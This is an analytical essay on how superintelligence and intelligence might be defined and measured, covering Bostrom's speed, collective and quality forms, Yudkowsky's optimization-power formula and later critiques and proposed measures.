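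On page 22, Bostrom writes that by superintelligence he normally means a system with "a superhuman level of general intelligence", which suggests a scale on which general intelligence rises. Earlier in the book, however, he describes general intelligence in machines as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. On that description, "general" refers mainly to breadth, and a machine can be superhuman across that range without having a single overall score. He does treat intelligence as a single variable when he writes an equation for its growth and draws minds along a line, but neither is part of his definition.

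In the note comparing his definition to Good's, Bostrom also compares it to Legg's, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg's formula gives every agent a total score, so a machine could outscore every human and still fail badly in some environments that matter to people. On Good's definition, one such failure would be enough to keep the machine from being superintelligent. On Bostrom's, the machine could still qualify if the failure were as trivial as being unable to dance a mazurka, but not if it were serious, however high the machine's total score.

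## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Forms of superintelligence*, the third chapter of his book, Bostrom (2014) defines three kinds. Speed superintelligence outdoes people by working faster than they do, collective superintelligence by combining the work of a great many of them, and quality superintelligence by thinking better than any of them can. He argues that all three could eventually achieve the same things, but he doesn't rank them by what they can do now.

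### A faster mind

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means something like several factors of ten. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human brain accurate enough to do much of the brain's intellectual work. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

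The outside world would seem almost still to such a mind. Bostrom imagines that you think at 10,000 times normal speed while a friend drops a teacup. You watch the cup fall for several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. His estimate is somewhat too long, since a cup takes just under half a second to fall one metre, which would feel like about an hour and a quarter.

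A fast mind would spend much of its time waiting for physical events. Bostrom expects it to prefer digital objects to physical ones, or to use tiny manipulators, which can move faster than large ones. Distance would also matter more. Light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so a digital mind sped up a million times would find a trip around the globe about as long as an airline passenger does today. Fast minds that wanted to talk at length might move into computers in the same building.

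Experiments are harder to speed up. *Superintelligence 5*, which opened a week's discussion in an online reading group on the book in October 2014, drew several comments about this. One participant wrote that a superintelligent drug developer would still have to follow patients for years to learn a treatment's effects, and that thinking faster wouldn't let anyone observe a once-a-decade cosmic event sooner. Another remarked that a farmer who was ten times quicker would not get ten summers a year. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than ours, a five-year drug trial would feel like 5,000 years. Such a mind might need fewer trials, because it could think longer about each result, but it couldn't shorten the ones it needed.

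A human-like mind might not cope with so much time. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge guessed that a sped-up human mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, three weeks would feel like more than 57,000 years, so even his guess allows for a mind with extraordinary endurance. Bostrom doubts that an emulation could live for thousands of subjective years without psychological problems. He adds that a brain with a fixed number of neurons has limited memory, so it would eventually have to forget something each time it learned something new.

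### A larger or better organised group

A collective superintelligence is "a system composed of a large number of smaller intellects" that together far outperform anything that exists today across many very general domains. Bostrom finds this idea less clear-cut than speed superintelligence but more familiar, because people have all dealt with firms, teams and governments but have never met a person whose mind runs at ten times the usual rate.

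Groups are good at problems that people can divide into parts, work on at the same time and check separately. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle, with different engineers working on different components, and running a hamburger franchise, with different staff running each restaurant. A group can improve by adding members, recruiting better ones or organising them better, but it would have to improve enormously to become a superintelligence. A 50% rise in the world's population would not be enough, nor would a teaching method that covered six hours of schoolwork in four.

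Bostrom's example of a change large enough to produce collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our present technology and a million times our population. If at least one person in every 10 billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at once, and new ideas and technologies would appear very quickly.

Phil Goetz, a participant in the reading group, doubted that more geniuses would mean proportionately more discoveries. He noted that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton. He thought the bottleneck was organisation, because scientists can read and absorb only a small part of what other scientists write. By his own count, the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000.

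Others thought that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. One participant, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that after he published a simple experiment, each further result required a much more complicated one. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. If either explanation is right, 700,000 geniuses would produce far less than 700,000 times as much as one. MegaEarth might still be a superintelligence, but its population alone doesn't establish this, because Bostrom's definition depends on what the group achieves.

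Some problems can't be divided among many people. Bostrom mentions *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote alone, and asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce an equivalent masterpiece. Groups can also be slow to respond. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can try to stop the thief at once, but then only one person is thinking. Target as a whole may have been much smarter than any individual when it planned for theft, but the planning probably took months or years.

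A group of computer programs could avoid some of these weaknesses. Bostrom notes that identical copies of a program could share a single goal, and that a billion copies could pool their memories periodically, so that each knew everything the others had learned in the previous hour. It is hard to say whether such copies are one mind or many. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) allow a single artificial superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel.

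Genewein and colleagues set such a high standard that they do not need to separate individuals from groups. In virtually all domains, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. It may do so through speed, numbers, better thinking or any mixture of these. They also assume a continuum of general intelligence as an informal guide, but one could apply their test without it.

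### A better mind

Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He calls intelligence quality "a somewhat murky concept", because nobody has experience of a mind whose quality is above the human range. So he explains it by comparing human minds with minds that lack something most people have.

Bostrom first compares humans with other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. Yet other animals lack complex structured language, and their ability to plan far ahead or reason abstractly is very limited. Bostrom infers that much of the difference comes from how human brains are built, and that neither speed nor numbers fully explains it. He writes that a quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us in quality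 as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

That sentence compares the sizes of two gaps, which seems to require a scale with meaningful distances. Bostrom has no such scale, but he also explains the idea without one. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes, although they are normal in most other respects. Some human talents therefore depend on specialised brain circuits, and there may be useful talents for which no human has the circuits. Bostrom says we would become superintelligent if we gained such a talent and it gave us as great an advantage as language did. Deciding whether a new talent is as useful as language would take judgement, but we could at least describe what it let people do.

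One candidate that came up in the reading group was the "codic cortex", which Yudkowsky had suggested a machine might have. It would be specialised in understanding computer code, as parts of our brains are specialised in sight. A programmer with this ability might see at a glance the errors that people now find only by running a program.

Talents of this kind do not necessarily require more computing power than a human brain has. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) proposes limiting an AI's hardware and software so that it is no more capable than an average person. The paper acknowledges that an AI limited to human speed by its hardware could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

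The definition guarantees only human speed, however, so a quality superintelligence might take as long as we do to read a book. According to *Superintelligence 5*, it could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, but it might not be better or faster at the work they already do. The post also points out that a system's quality can improve in several ways, so it is unclear what multiplying it by some number would mean. It is clear what it means to be ten times as fast or to have ten times as many minds, but nobody has explained what ten times the quality would mean.

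### Three minds and three tasks

Suppose we give the same three tasks to a mind like a good researcher's but 1,000 times faster, to a group of 1,000 good researchers, and to one thinker who works at human speed but can grasp concepts no human can. The group is far too small to be a collective superintelligence, but it has the same kind of advantage as one. The fast mind has one robot body that moves no faster than a person.

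The first task is a long proof that takes 1,000 hours of reasoning, with each step depending on the one before. It relies on a concept that no ordinary researcher is likely to discover. The better thinker finishes in 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The group can't divide the proof, and none of its members has the concept. The fast mind could do 1,000 hours of reasoning in one hour, but it may search for a thousand subjective years without finding the concept.

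The second task is to look for a letter in 1,000 boxes of paper. Each box takes an hour to search, with 50 minutes spent handling the paper and 10 spent reading it. Each member of the group takes one box, so the group finishes in an hour. The fast mind needs only 10 minutes to read everything, but its body needs about 833 hours to handle the paper. The better thinker would need 1,000 hours to search every box, though a clever guess might shorten the job.

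In the third task, a negotiator needs to know within ten seconds whether any two clauses of a forty-page contract conflict. Ten seconds feel like two hours and 47 minutes to the fast mind, so it can read the contract on its computer and think it over. The better thinker has time to read only a few lines, and the group doesn't have time to hand out the pages.

| Task | Mind 1,000 times faster | Group of 1,000 | Better thinker |
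|---|---|---|---|
| Long proof that needs a new concept | May never finish | May never finish | 1,000 hours |
| Search of 1,000 boxes of paper | About 833 hours | 1 hour | Up to 1,000 hours |
| Answer about a contract in ten seconds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

Each of the three does best at one task, so none dominates another. This result depends on the details of the tasks. If the proof needed no new concept, the fast mind would finish it first, in an hour. If somebody had already scanned the letters, the fast mind and the group would both need 10 minutes to read them. The fast mind would then dominate the group, because it would do at least as well at all three tasks and better at one.

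*Superintelligence 5* ranks speed above numbers. It argues that a fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable group at any task the group can do, because a group can use its numbers only if the task can be divided, and its members lose time communicating. The post considers one exception, that groups often combine varied knowledge and approaches, but argues that a single fast system could use varied approaches at different times.

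That reply works less well for a sped-up copy of one human brain. If such a brain must eventually forget old things to learn new ones, as Bostrom suggests, it can't hold everything that 1,000 specialists know, so the group could have an advantage again if the scanned letters were in forty languages. A machine with a much larger memory would not have this limit and might outperform the group in all purely digital work. The group's surest advantage is its 1,000 pairs of hands, which is a physical advantage rather than an intellectual one.

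### What each form could build

Bostrom distinguishes a superintelligence's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it could do after creating other kinds of intelligence. He writes that "there may be no definite ordering" of the three forms by direct reach, because so much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how much better the better one is. But he suggests that quality superintelligence would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", since it could solve problems that the others, for all practical purposes, could not. In the example, the better thinker is the most capable in that sense even though it comes last in the search and fails to answer the negotiator.

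The indirect reaches of the three forms, by contrast, are equal, because any form could in time develop the technology to create the others. A fast mind could spend subjective centuries designing a better one, and a huge civilisation could learn to copy brains and speed them up. Bostrom adds that humanity's indirect reach is the same if we can eventually create any form of superintelligence, though any of the three could create the others sooner than we could create the first.

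This argument assumes that a mind can build a better one. The assumption is reasonable, since programmers have built chess programs that beat every human player, but it doesn't hold for every mind. A dog's mind would be unlikely to design a human brain, however fast it ran. The equality therefore applies only to minds above some threshold of ability, and Bostrom must assume that people are already above it.

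A capable system might also fail to use its indirect reach. Bostrom thinks a collective of human-like minds could conceivably be superhuman at economic work but not at strategy. It could have all the engineers it needed to build a better mind and still never organise the project, or start it without proper precautions.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) treats indirect reach as if it were direct. The paper uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a machine with more general abilities than a human being. It argues that an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms, so AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that this settles by definition how quickly one would lead to the other. But a machine that needs fifty years to design a faster one is not itself fast during those years. Using "AGI" only for machines that are already superintelligent would not tell us how long a less capable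 machine would take to become superintelligent.

### Whether quality is only speed

The reading group discussed an argument that Bostrom had raised in 1997. Since a person with enough paper can follow any program by hand, a quality superintelligence might differ from an ordinary person only in speed. If so, all three forms might fit on one scale.

Bostrom replied that what matters is what a system can do in practice, and the practical difference is large. He puts the speed of a modern microprocessor at about two billion cycles per second. A person who worked through one cycle per second without rest would need 63 years to reproduce one second of the processor's work. A mind 1,000 times faster would still need 23 days, and one a million times faster would need 33 minutes. These figures are optimistic because a single cycle can involve more arithmetic than anyone can do by hand in a second.

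One participant in the reading group replied that somebody has to choose the program. A monkey with an extremely fast computer might want unlimited bananas, but it would have no idea how to use the computer to get them. A person who follows a superintelligence's program by hand is better off than the monkey only because somebody else supplied the program. Working out what to do may be the part that requires higher-quality intelligence.

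Another participant argued that speed and quality improve a system in different ways. A program that runs 10% faster finishes every task a little sooner. But suppose the task is to divide a network in two so that the number of links between the halves is within 15% of the largest possible. A program whose answers are usually 20% below the maximum isn't good enough, however fast it runs. If somebody improves the method so that its answers are always within 15% of the maximum, the program can easily do a task it couldn't do before.

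Speed can sometimes produce quality, so the distinction is not always sharp. As one participant pointed out, an experimenter can reduce errors just by running more trials. Someone observing from outside could also mistake a better method for a faster computer. If one method of searching n items takes n² steps and another takes n log₂ n, the second needs about 50,000 times fewer steps for a million items. Bostrom accepts that speed and quality are hard to distinguish in AI systems that don't imitate the brain, since there is no human original to compare their speed with.

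For any one task, it may make sense to ask how much faster an ordinary person would have to be to match a better thinker. The answer could be 50,000 times for the search, but for the proof it depends on whether the person ever finds the missing concept, and there might be no finite answer. Because the answers differ so much between tasks, combining them into one measure of quality requires deciding how much each task counts.

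Speed and group size can be measured, but neither is a measure of intelligence. *Superintelligence 5* considers the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person who is ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a little quicker than one. The same factor of ten gives very different improvements, and quality has no such figure.

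## Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

Unlike Good and Bostrom, Yudkowsky offered a formula. It measures optimization power, his term for how successful a mind has been at bringing about what it wants. For any one problem, the formula gives a scale with a zero and a unit. But it measures what a mind achieved on one occasion, and Yudkowsky struggled to turn it into a measure of intelligence.

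### Counting outcomes

In *Optimization*, posted on 13 September, Yudkowsky (2008) began with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car has very roughly 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would produce a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would almost always stop it from working. Arrangements at least as good as the Corolla are therefore extremely rare, and Yudkowsky suggested using their rarity to measure the power of the process that produced the car.

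The calculation requires a set of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which ranks them by how much the mind in question wants them. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the mind achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Yudkowsky measures optimization power in bits. Each additional bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome in the top half scores at least 1 bit, one in the top quarter at least 2, and a one-in-a-million outcome about 20.

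Suppose a woman has a panel of ten on/off switches and ranks all 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings, with no ties. If she reaches the fourth best, four settings are at least as good as the one she reached, so the share is 4/1,024, or 1/256, and she scores 8 bits.

| Setting she reaches | Share at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| Second best | 2/1,024 | 9 bits |
| Fourth best | 4/1,024 | 8 bits |
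| 512th best | 512/1,024 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 1,024/1,024 | 0 bits |

Nobody can score more than 10 bits on this panel, however intelligent they are. If outcomes are counted this way, any problem with finitely many outcomes has a highest possible score, but a problem with infinitely many may not. For example, if a dart player aims for the end of a line one metre long, landing within a millimetre of it scores about 10 bits and landing within a thousandth of a millimetre scores about 20. She could always have landed closer and scored higher.

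Distances on this scale measure rarity, not value. Moving from the worst setting to the 512th best adds 1 bit, and so does moving from second best to best, even if she barely cares about the second improvement. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raised this as an objection. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits rarer than the human one but only slightly better, and such an AI, according to the post, "is not one to fear". In one commenter's example, half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so one bit is enough to reach that level and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Another commenter thought the formula should not account for this, because the problem itself leaves little room for improvement.

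Another difficulty is that scores from separate problems add up. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits the first time. If somebody scrambles the puzzle and the machine solves it again, its total is 6 bits, although it has become no better at solving the puzzle. The commenter suggested treating the total as the amount of optimization the machine has done, and its expected score on a single attempt as its power.

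### Preferences and baselines

The same setting of the ten switches can get very different scores, depending on what the woman wants and on what the switches would do without her. Yudkowsky's general formula uses the probability that something at least as good would have happened if no mind had been trying to bring it about, so outcomes don't have to count equally. The table gives the score for turning all ten switches on under different assumptions.

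| What she wants | Chance that each switch is on if left alone | Score for all ten on |
|---|---|---|
| As many on as possible | 50% | 10 bits |
| The first one on, and nothing else | 50% | 1 bit |
| As many off as possible | 50% | 0 bits |
| As many on as possible | 90% | About 1.5 bits |
| As many on as possible | 10% | About 33 bits |

If the switches could never turn on by themselves, the probability in the formula would be zero, and anyone who could flip ten switches would get an infinite score. That score would result from the assumption about the switches, not from any unusual ability.

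The score also depends on which outcomes one includes. Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure, pointed out that many searches have no natural boundary. Suppose the task is to find the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. One could search all programs smaller than one gigabyte or all programs smaller than ten. The longer programs are all worse, so the task is the same, but there are so many of them that including them raises the score for the same answer by about 72 billion bits.

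A reader of mattmacdermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gave an example in which the score depends on a person's preferences. She has two buttons. One brings about the best possible world by her standards, and the other gives her a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first scores vastly higher. The reader also noted that someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home would seem to have enormous optimization power. A realistic baseline can reduce some of these oddities, since getting a taco is more likely in Berkeley than in a desert. But the reader thought choosing the baseline was most of the problem, because you can't know how likely someone is to get a taco without any effort unless you already know a good deal about how hard it is to get one.

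Preferences are also difficult to observe. If thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, one could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about what a mind wants is justified only if it makes the facts shorter to describe. Stating the sequence takes about 30 bits, and so does stating that a mind wanted it, so assuming a mind saves nothing. By contrast, the short statement that Deep Blue wants to win at chess helps to predict the outcomes of many games.

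### Ten million identical bits

A commenter called Toby used two tasks to argue against the measure. In each, a program has to output ten million bits. In the first task, all the bits must be the same. In the second, they must form an MP3 file that plays a pleasant song.

There are 2^10,000,000 possible outputs. Only two satisfy the rule about neighbouring bits, all zeros and all ones, so a program that succeeds scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more outputs would play a pleasant song, so a program that produces one scores lower. Yet a few lines of code can print ten million zeros, whereas composing a song takes far more time and memory. Toby thought a program that wrote songs showed more intelligence.

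Yudkowsky replied that printing identical bits seems easy to people because they immediately see the short program that does it, without noticing any effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle over every bit, yet find it very easy to sing in MP3 files. Someone who could only submit random outputs to a black box that accepted or rejected them would take longer to find an acceptable string of identical bits than an acceptable song. Yudkowsky concluded that how impressive a solution is to humans is a separate notion, which one should construct from optimization power and facts about how humans think.

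He used the same distinction to explain why people often said that AI had made no progress. They gave machines no credit for solutions that seemed obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail could never have found those solutions. So they noticed only the cases where a program did worse than the obvious solution.

Another reader questioned the black box. If the box showed how close an output was to passing, the program could adjust the bits after each attempt, and the identical bits would again be much easier to produce than the song. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore depends on the box revealing as little as possible.

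Problems can also differ in difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on human impressions. A commenter on the 2012 post compared subtraction with a logical puzzle. The subtraction task is to find the number that, added to one given number, gives another. The puzzle is to find values of true and false for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. If the problems are chosen so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, success at either earns the same number of bits. But an ordinary computer can subtract very large numbers almost instantly, while no known method solves every formula of this kind quickly. A program that could do so would be far more useful than a calculator, but its score would not reflect this.

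Yudkowsky knew that some spaces are easier to search than others, but he wanted to measure only how rare a good outcome was, not how hard a particular mind had to work to find it. His reply to Toby successfully defends that measure, but it also means that one can't infer a mind's intelligence from its score on a task.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Hanson asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky said he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain, and that his next post would explain the difference.

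Later commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* thought of clearer examples. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. An AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then takes over the energy of a star to make sure the coin is gone. A brilliant AI that cannot affect anything outside itself would score zero.

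Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". The cross-domain requirement excludes bees, beavers and the chess computer Deep Blue. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Deep Blue was a very powerful optimizer of chess positions, but it could not stop an opponent from kicking the computer off the table.

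Natural selection meets that requirement, since it has produced bees, beavers and people. But it fails on efficiency, because a design is tested only when an animal is born with it and leaves more or fewer descendants. Yudkowsky considered natural selection extremely stupid by human standards, despite what it had produced.

Yudkowsky didn't require intelligence to work in every conceivable domain. According to the "no-free-lunch" theorems, no search method does better than the others when averaged over all possible problems. He took this to rule out a mind that could optimize in every possible universe. He thought people operate in a much narrower but still very broad class of environments, which are orderly and not too complicated.

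To measure efficiency, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. He had made the same suggestion in *Optimization*, where a commenter explained that resources matter because, with unlimited time and attempts, the best method is usually to try every possibility, which takes no intelligence.

But dividing gives strange results. Suppose a program guesses at random and keeps its best guess. After 1,000 guesses, its best will typically be in the top thousandth of outcomes, which is worth about 10 bits, or one bit per 100 guesses. After a million guesses, it will have about 20 bits, or one bit per 50,000 guesses. By this measure, the program has become 500 times less intelligent, although it has only run the same method for longer.

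### Hanson's production function

Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources "makes little sense" and suggested using a production function, which gives the output of a process for each combination of inputs. The number of loaves a bakery makes, for example, depends on its flour, ovens and bakers, and an economist can ask how many more loaves one additional baker would produce if everything else stayed the same. One could similarly ask how output on a particular task changes with a system's computing power or memory, or with a person's IQ.

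Hanson didn't claim that this would yield a general measure of intelligence. He thought the hard part would be grouping very different tasks and inputs into a few categories, and then deciding which inputs or features counted as the system's intelligence. He thought it was difficult even to study how people's output varies with IQ, as researchers had done, and he couldn't see how to extend the method to arbitrary systems and a very wide range of tasks.

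Yudkowsky replied on 29 October in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he listed what he wanted from a definition. It should be quantitative, and it should not take human beings as its standard. He compared using IQ to designing the first aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon. The definition should also give credit for creative shortcuts, such as plucking the opponent's queen off the chessboard, and allow comparisons between minds that want different things. It should let an observer recognise intelligence in a system without assuming in advance what the system wants. He also thought a measure should ideally be calculable, but admitted that his own fell short because nobody can calculate exact optimization power for a real-world problem.

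Yudkowsky doubted that a production function could satisfy these requirements. It works best with goods that one can add up, such as flour, but a second copy of a computer file is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first. Economists compare unlike goods by their market prices. He objected that using prices to measure an economy's intelligence relies on the valuations of hedge funds and other traders, whose intelligence is part of what one wants to measure. He also asked whether dividing a small increase in output by a small increase in resources was much less naive than dividing total output by total resources. That kind of rate became central to his own work by 2013, when he identified the returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue for an intelligence explosion.

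Yudkowsky conceded Hanson's main point, however. He called the division by resources "handwaving" and gave an example of the problem. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion arithmetic operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed.

Dividing optimization power by resources gives the two minds the same score, even though they may perform very differently relative to random guessing. If each guess takes one operation, a trillion random guesses will typically reach about 40 bits, so the first mind may be doing no better than chance. A guesser would need about 10^24 operations to reach 80 bits, while the second mind needs only two trillion, about 600 billion times fewer.

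Yudkowsky then explained that by efficiency he had meant that human engineers, given the same 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments as natural selection, would make far better products than biology has made. That comparison ranks engineers above natural selection but doesn't establish by how much. "I might have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences," he wrote, instead of being able to quantify them.

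Such an ordering leaves some pairs of minds unranked even within one domain. Suppose one mind scores 20 bits on a task when given an hour and 22 when given a hundred hours, while another scores 15 and 40. The first does better with an hour and the second with a hundred, so neither ranks above the other. One of Yudkowsky's readers raised this possibility and suggested that the ability to use additional resources might be a separate dimension of intelligence.

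Considering several domains instead of one creates more such pairs. Yudkowsky gave no rule for combining a mind's scores in chess, engineering and persuasion, although the word "cross-domain" suggests that all of them matter. He compared his idea to Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence but didn't adopt their formula for a total score. When Toby asked him for an example of measuring intelligence and not just optimization power, Yudkowsky called it a reasonable question and promised to respond.

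The concession does not affect the formula for optimization power, which still assigns a number to each outcome once someone specifies the preferences and the baseline. Yudkowsky recommended using that number to measure a mind's impact on the world regardless of the resources it used, so a rich fool may have more impact than a poor genius.

### The search for a better measure in 2023

In 2023, mattmacdermott and a colleague tried to make the vague concept of optimization precise, as Claude Shannon had done for information by measuring it in bits. They started with Yudkowsky's formula, which gives a score of 2 bits for reaching the second best of eight outcomes, and wanted it to account for how much better one outcome is than another. They thought reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

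This requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Economists derive these numbers from a person's choices between gambles. If she is indifferent between a pear for certain and a coin toss between an apple and nothing, then the pear's utility is halfway between that of nothing and that of the apple. But her choices do not determine the zero point or the size of the unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Assigning 0, 1 and 2 to nothing, the pear and the apple describes her choices as well as assigning 50, 60 and 70, so a good measure of optimization should give the same answer for both.

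*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considered measuring each outcome's utility from the worst outcome upward, then calculating the share of the utility expected by default that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This removes the arbitrary zero and unit, but the result depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome could never happen. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0 and 1. All the utility above the worst comes from the better outcome, so the share is 100% and achieving it scores 0 bits. Adding an impossible catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 raises the score for the same achievement to almost 1 bit.

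In a follow-up that August, the two authors wrote down the conditions that an ideal measure would satisfy. It compares the probabilities of different outcomes after an action with the probabilities by default. Six of the conditions are mathematical:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities should not make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number should not change the score.
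- Adding the same number to all utilities should not change it either.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was should score zero.
- An action with higher expected utility should score more.
- If one tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the score should be the average of their two scores, and likewise for other odds.

They added an informal condition that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". By "interesting" they meant that it should offer insights that are hard to get from utilities alone.

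The six mathematical conditions do not contradict one another. The authors proved that a measure satisfies all of them only if it is expected utility in another form, with zero at the default and some choice of unit. One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes, such as getting the apple and getting nothing. If an action raises a person's expected utility from 3 to 7, and the apple is worth 2 more to her than nothing, the action scores 2. A different pair of outcomes could give a different score. The authors found such measures uninteresting, so the six conditions conflict with the informal one. They called the theorem "moderately strong evidence" that no measure could satisfy all seven, but left open the possibility that a cleverly chosen unit would produce something useful.

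The theorem also limits comparisons between minds. With the apple as a unit, one can compare two actions by the same person, but the apple may not be worth the same to somebody else, or to a machine that has no use for apples. Without a common unit, one can't say which of two minds with different aims has done more to satisfy its preferences.

Yudkowsky's formula fails three of the six conditions, according to the follow-up. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another gives an even chance of the best and the worst, for an expected utility of 2. The safe action scores about 0.58 bits and the gamble averages about 0.79, so the formula gives the worse choice a higher score. Doing nothing also has a positive average score, about 0.72 bits, because luck sometimes produces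 a good outcome.

These results are less damaging than they may seem, because the authors averaged the scores of individual outcomes, while Yudkowsky had suggested a different method for uncertain plans. In both *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, he proposed counting how many of the possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. By that method, the safe action would score higher than the gamble. Alex Altair, a researcher who has also worked on measuring optimization, thinks utilities don't belong in the measure at all. In his view, optimization only requires a system to move up an ordering of outcomes, while agents choosing between gambles also need utilities.

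The follow-up's most promising alternative came from Scott Garrabrant, who dropped the condition about averages. His measure is the size of the smallest change to the default probabilities that would give an expected utility as high as the one an action achieves. The action therefore gets no credit for changes that don't raise expected utility. He suggested measuring the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard formula from information theory.

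Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five mathematical conditions, but it can give very large scores on small problems. Suppose a switch is on half the time by default, and a person wants it on. If she raises the probability to 90%, she scores about 0.74 bits, and at 99% she scores about 2.33. If she makes certain that it is on, her score is infinite, whereas Yudkowsky's formula gives 1 bit for the same result, so the infinity comes from the choice of scale.

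One reader questioned whether a measure of optimization should follow utility. If a person wants to maximise her income, a menial job may earn her more than a successful robbery, but the robbery might be harder to carry out. The authors thought this objection was reasonable, though they could also see why one might give credit only for useful results. They had no plans to continue the work and wondered whether utility functions might already be the concept they were looking for.

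### Prediction and steering

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence. They describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement on the book's website, they compare the word "intelligence" to the word "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but both turn some other form of energy into motion. In the same way, they consider anything that predicts and steers to be intelligent, however it works inside.

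They argue that predictions can be scored objectively. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If its reward is the probability it gave to the true outcome, answering honestly earns an average of 0.68 and claiming to be 100% certain earns 0.8, so the AI learns to exaggerate. If its reward is the logarithm of that probability, answering honestly earns the most on average, because the penalty for ruling out something that then happens is infinite.

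Another advantage of the logarithm is that the total doesn't depend on how one divides up the questions. If the AI gives an 80% probability to a blue sky and, independently, 50% to dry ground, it gives 40% to both. If both turn out to be true, it loses about 0.32 bits on the sky and 1 bit on the ground, which add up to the 1.32 bits it would lose on a single question about both.

Prediction can therefore be measured on a scale, even in the same unit as optimization power. But a predictor has a total score only for a particular list of questions, and the choice of list may determine which predictor ranks first. The supplement gives the example of the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices across a huge number of companies better than any person can. Warren Buffett nevertheless made twelve billion dollars in six years by investing in Bank of America when the market undervalued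 it. Buffett was better than the market on that company but worse on most others, so neither dominated.

Steering is harder to score because different minds steer towards different things. If somebody ends up with a pineapple pizza, we can't tell whether she ordered well unless we know whether she likes pineapple. Yudkowsky's 2008 formula deals with this by taking the mind's preferences as given. The supplement doesn't put a number on steering, but it keeps the idea behind the formula. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page on the book's site, points out that a person playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky made much the same point about Deep Blue in 2008.

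*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, objects that this definition combines understanding with acting, and so assumes what the book is trying to prove. If intelligence includes steering, every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it.

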